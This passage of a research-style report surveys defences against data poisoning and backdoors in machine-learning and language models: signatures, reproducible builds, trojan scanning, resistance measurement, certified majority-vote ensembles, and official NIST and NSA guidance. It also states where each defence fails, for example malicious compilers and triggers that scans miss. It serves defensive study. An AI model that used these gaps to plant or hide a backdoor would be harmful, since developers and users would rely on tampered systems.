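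### What each defence establishes

Each of the usual defences answers a narrow question, and an attacker can often get around it by acting at another stage.

| Defence | What a successful check tells the victim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one whose hash somebody published | The original file was already malicious |
| Digital signature | Somebody with the publisher's private key signed this exact file | The publisher is dishonest, or an attacker controls the key or the build system |
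| Pinned version | The installer will keep using the chosen version | The chosen version is malicious |
| Reproducible build | The program really comes from the published source code | The source code or the compiler is malicious |
| Data provenance | Where the data came from and who changed it | The original source contained poison |
| Model scanning | The scanner found none of the signs it looks for | The backdoor is of another kind, or is outside the model file |
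| Independent toolchains | Two separate sets of tools give matching results on the inputs tested | Both used the same poisoned data, or nobody tested the trigger |

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same program. Comparing a rebuilt program with the released one would have exposed the LiteLLM release of March 2026, whose malicious code was not in the public source. It wouldn't expose Thompson's compiler, because everyone who rebuilt a program with that compiler would get the same backdoor.

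A victim can address that problem by compiling the model with two unrelated compilers. If only one is malicious, the two versions will give different outputs when the trigger appears. The trigger is unlikely to appear in ordinary tests, so the victim has to compare the versions on live inputs, which again doubles the computation. Clifford and colleagues advise against using separate compilers for separate layers of one model. This gives attackers more compilers to target, and an infected compiler for the first layer could still do great damage.

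For model scanning, the best evidence comes from the US intelligence research programme TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that teams developed two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and suits small models, especially when the defender has clean models for comparison, but works much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates a backdoor. It needs far more computing power and was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

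Methods that worked on images often failed on text unless they were heavily adapted. Scanners also have to deal with "natural" trojans, false shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as expecting grass wherever there is a cow. Reese and colleagues think large language models make the traditional methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. A clean scan of a large language model is therefore weak evidence that it has no trojan.

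### Malicious packages with valid signatures

A correctly signed package can still be malicious, which is a common objection to signing. LiteLLM acknowledged that in the second attack on it, in October 2026, its own release system built and signed the malicious version, which had not happened in the March attack. Clifford and colleagues point out more generally that anyone who trusts a signature must also trust the signer's whole supply chain.

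Reproducible builds don't close this gap either. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a runtime extension can be signed and reproducible and still tamper with a model's weights.

Signing is still useful despite this objection. Anyone who controls a mirror or a network connection can replace an unsigned package, but to compromise a signed one, an attacker has to steal a key, break into a build system or get malicious code past the maintainers. Signing mostly raises F, so on its own it won't stop an attacker who expects thousands of victims.

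Signatures and hashes are also useful after an attack. A company that records the hash of every library it used in training can tell within minutes whether a new warning concerns it. Clifford and colleagues want this kind of provenance for the entire pipeline, including records of the data, the settings and the compiler. They urge people who use models in safety-critical systems to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify, even though this may make the models slower.

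### Measuring resistance to poison

Provenance can show that a page came from a particular website, but not that the page is harmless. A developer who trains on the open web will probably include some poisoned data, so it helps to know how much a model can tolerate.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (*Mithridates*, 2023) propose a way to measure a model's resistance to backdoors without knowing which attack will come. They teach the model an artificial backdoor whose trigger covers 5% to 10% of each input. A model learns such a large trigger very easily, so they argue that any realistic backdoor would need more poison. They then raise the poisoned share of the data until the artificial backdoor suddenly starts to work, and call that share the resistance point.

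Developers already search for the training settings that give the best accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov included the resistance point in this search and found settings that raised resistance three to five times, with only a slight loss of accuracy. This takes little extra effort, but they tested it on tasks much smaller than pretraining a large language model, and their method doesn't cover attacks on the supply chain.

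Better settings would also mainly add to the work an attacker does once, however many companies the attack reaches. If they tripled the number of documents needed from the 250 in Souly and colleagues' work, an attacker who relies on web comments would have to try about 570,000 pages instead of 190,000. That one campaign could still affect every company that uses the crawl.

### A guarantee by majority vote

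Some defences offer a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts, trains a sub-model on each, and decides each answer by a vote among the sub-models.

A hash function decides which part each example belongs to. It uses only the example's own content, so adding a new example doesn't move any of the others. One inserted example can therefore affect only one sub-model. In the worst case, it takes one vote from the winning answer and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is safe from p inserted examples whenever

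n₁ − n₂ > 2p

Suppose 11 sub-models vote on a picture, eight for "dog" and three for "cat". Two poisoned examples could at worst change the vote to six against five, which is still "dog", but three could reverse the result.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like or how clever the attacker is. It also holds when the data is already poisoned, because a large enough lead means the clean data would have produced the same answer. Changing an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered example may land in a different part. The developer also has to make training repeatable by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds.

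The method lowers accuracy because each sub-model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many training images an attacker could insert or remove with half of the test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Dataset | Sub-models | Images per sub-model | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
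|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Handwritten digits are so simple that a model can learn a lot from 50 of them. CIFAR-10 is harder. With 1,000 sub-models, the vote is wrong more than half the time, so no guarantee can cover half the images. Even the best CIFAR-10 result, a guarantee against nine changes, doesn't cover the checkerboard attack described earlier, which altered 20 images and so counts as 40 changes.

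*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can do much better than partitioning. It conjectures that if a task takes at least n examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/n. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of this limit if the sub-models learn as efficiently as possible. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, but it fits the table well.

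### What 250 poisoned documents would require

An answer is guaranteed against 250 poisoned documents only if it leads the runner-up by more than 500 votes. That takes at least 501 sub-models, even if they all agree. If 60% chose the winning answer and 30% chose the runner-up, it would take 1,667.

Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. If a developer split those tokens among 501 sub-models, each would get about 519 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which would be far too small for a useful chatbot. The developer could instead give every sub-model 13 billion parameters, but all of them would be badly undertrained. Together they would also have 6.5 trillion parameters, and the developer would have to run all 501 to produce each answer.

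Fine-tuning is more promising, because a model that already knows a language needs fewer examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to generated text. A vote on text is harder to certify than a vote on a label, because changing one token affects all the later ones, so the sub-models vote on each token in turn. The paper also calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful output, which is often more relevant than whether the wording could change at all.

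One test of this defence used an agent that chooses software tools. The agent ran on an ensemble of 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a separate part of a set of 50,000 examples. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a wrong tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running the copies in parallel would reduce the time but require far more hardware.

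Longer answers were much harder to protect. With 20 sub-models trained on human preferences, the best method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens would stay the same if one example was poisoned. With nine poisoned examples, it guaranteed about one token on average.

The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies in the tool test started from the same pretrained model. If poisoned web data had already given that model a backdoor, every copy could inherit it, and they might all vote for the attacker's answer. The guarantee also assumes that the software has not been compromised, since a malicious loss function or compiler could affect every sub-model at once.

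The two papers that discuss triggers seem to disagree about whether such a guarantee covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) includes backdoors that come from poisoned data, while Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with triggers as an open problem. They probably differ in emphasis. A large lead on an input that contains the trigger protects that answer, but a large lead on the same input without the trigger doesn't show what will happen when somebody adds it.

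Voting may work much better in practice than the guarantee suggests, because the guarantee assumes that a single poisoned example can take over a sub-model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few to take over a model. If a developer trained five sub-models and the 250 documents were spread evenly, each would get 50. An attacker who knew the hash function could aim the documents at particular sub-models, but would have to take over three of the five, which might require 300 to 750 documents.

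Ghitu and Wicker found some support for this with a real attack that made models mention a chosen name or topic. They poisoned 10% of the preference data, a much larger share than any guarantee could cover. Voting among 20 sub-models reduced the attack's success rate in every test. In the most vulnerable case, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. Using five or 20 sub-models still takes a lot of compute for a large language model, but far less than using 501.

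### Official guidance

Official guidance covers some of these problems, but both main documents are older than much of the evidence. The latest edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues dates from March 2025. NIST planned to update it every year, but the OECD's database of AI policies still listed the 2025 edition when an analyst revised the entry in May 2026.

The taxonomy classifies attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also discusses possible defences and their limits. Its categories can describe any single precomputed attack, but they don't include the number of victims who share a library or dataset. An organisation that uses the taxonomy to assess its own risks would have to add that number to its assessment.

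In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies published version 1.0 of their guidance, *AI Data Security*. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift (gradual change in the data a system receives). ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* describes ten broad steps, starting with checking where data comes from. The agencies also recommend hashes to detect changes and digital signatures for trusted revisions.

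This guidance is useful against an attacker who replaces images at an old web address or tampers with a stored dataset. It helps less against a page that contained poison from the start, because the hash and the provenance record would be correct. The guidance covers only data, so an organisation that followed all of it could still train with a malicious loss function or compile its model with ImpNet.

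Both documents also appeared before October 2025, when Souly and colleagues showed that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. In a training set of a billion documents, a poisoning rate of 0.0001% would mean 1,000 poisoned documents, four times as many as those experiments needed. A developer who reads older research might conclude that such a rate is harmless.

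Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary security frameworks with concrete technical instructions for protecting AI systems throughout their development. They note that RAND, a US research organisation, has published a detailed framework for preventing the theft of model weights, but that nobody has written an equivalent for tampering. Their own proposals focus on the most advanced models, so smaller organisations that use the same libraries and web data would still have to work out for themselves which checks they can afford.
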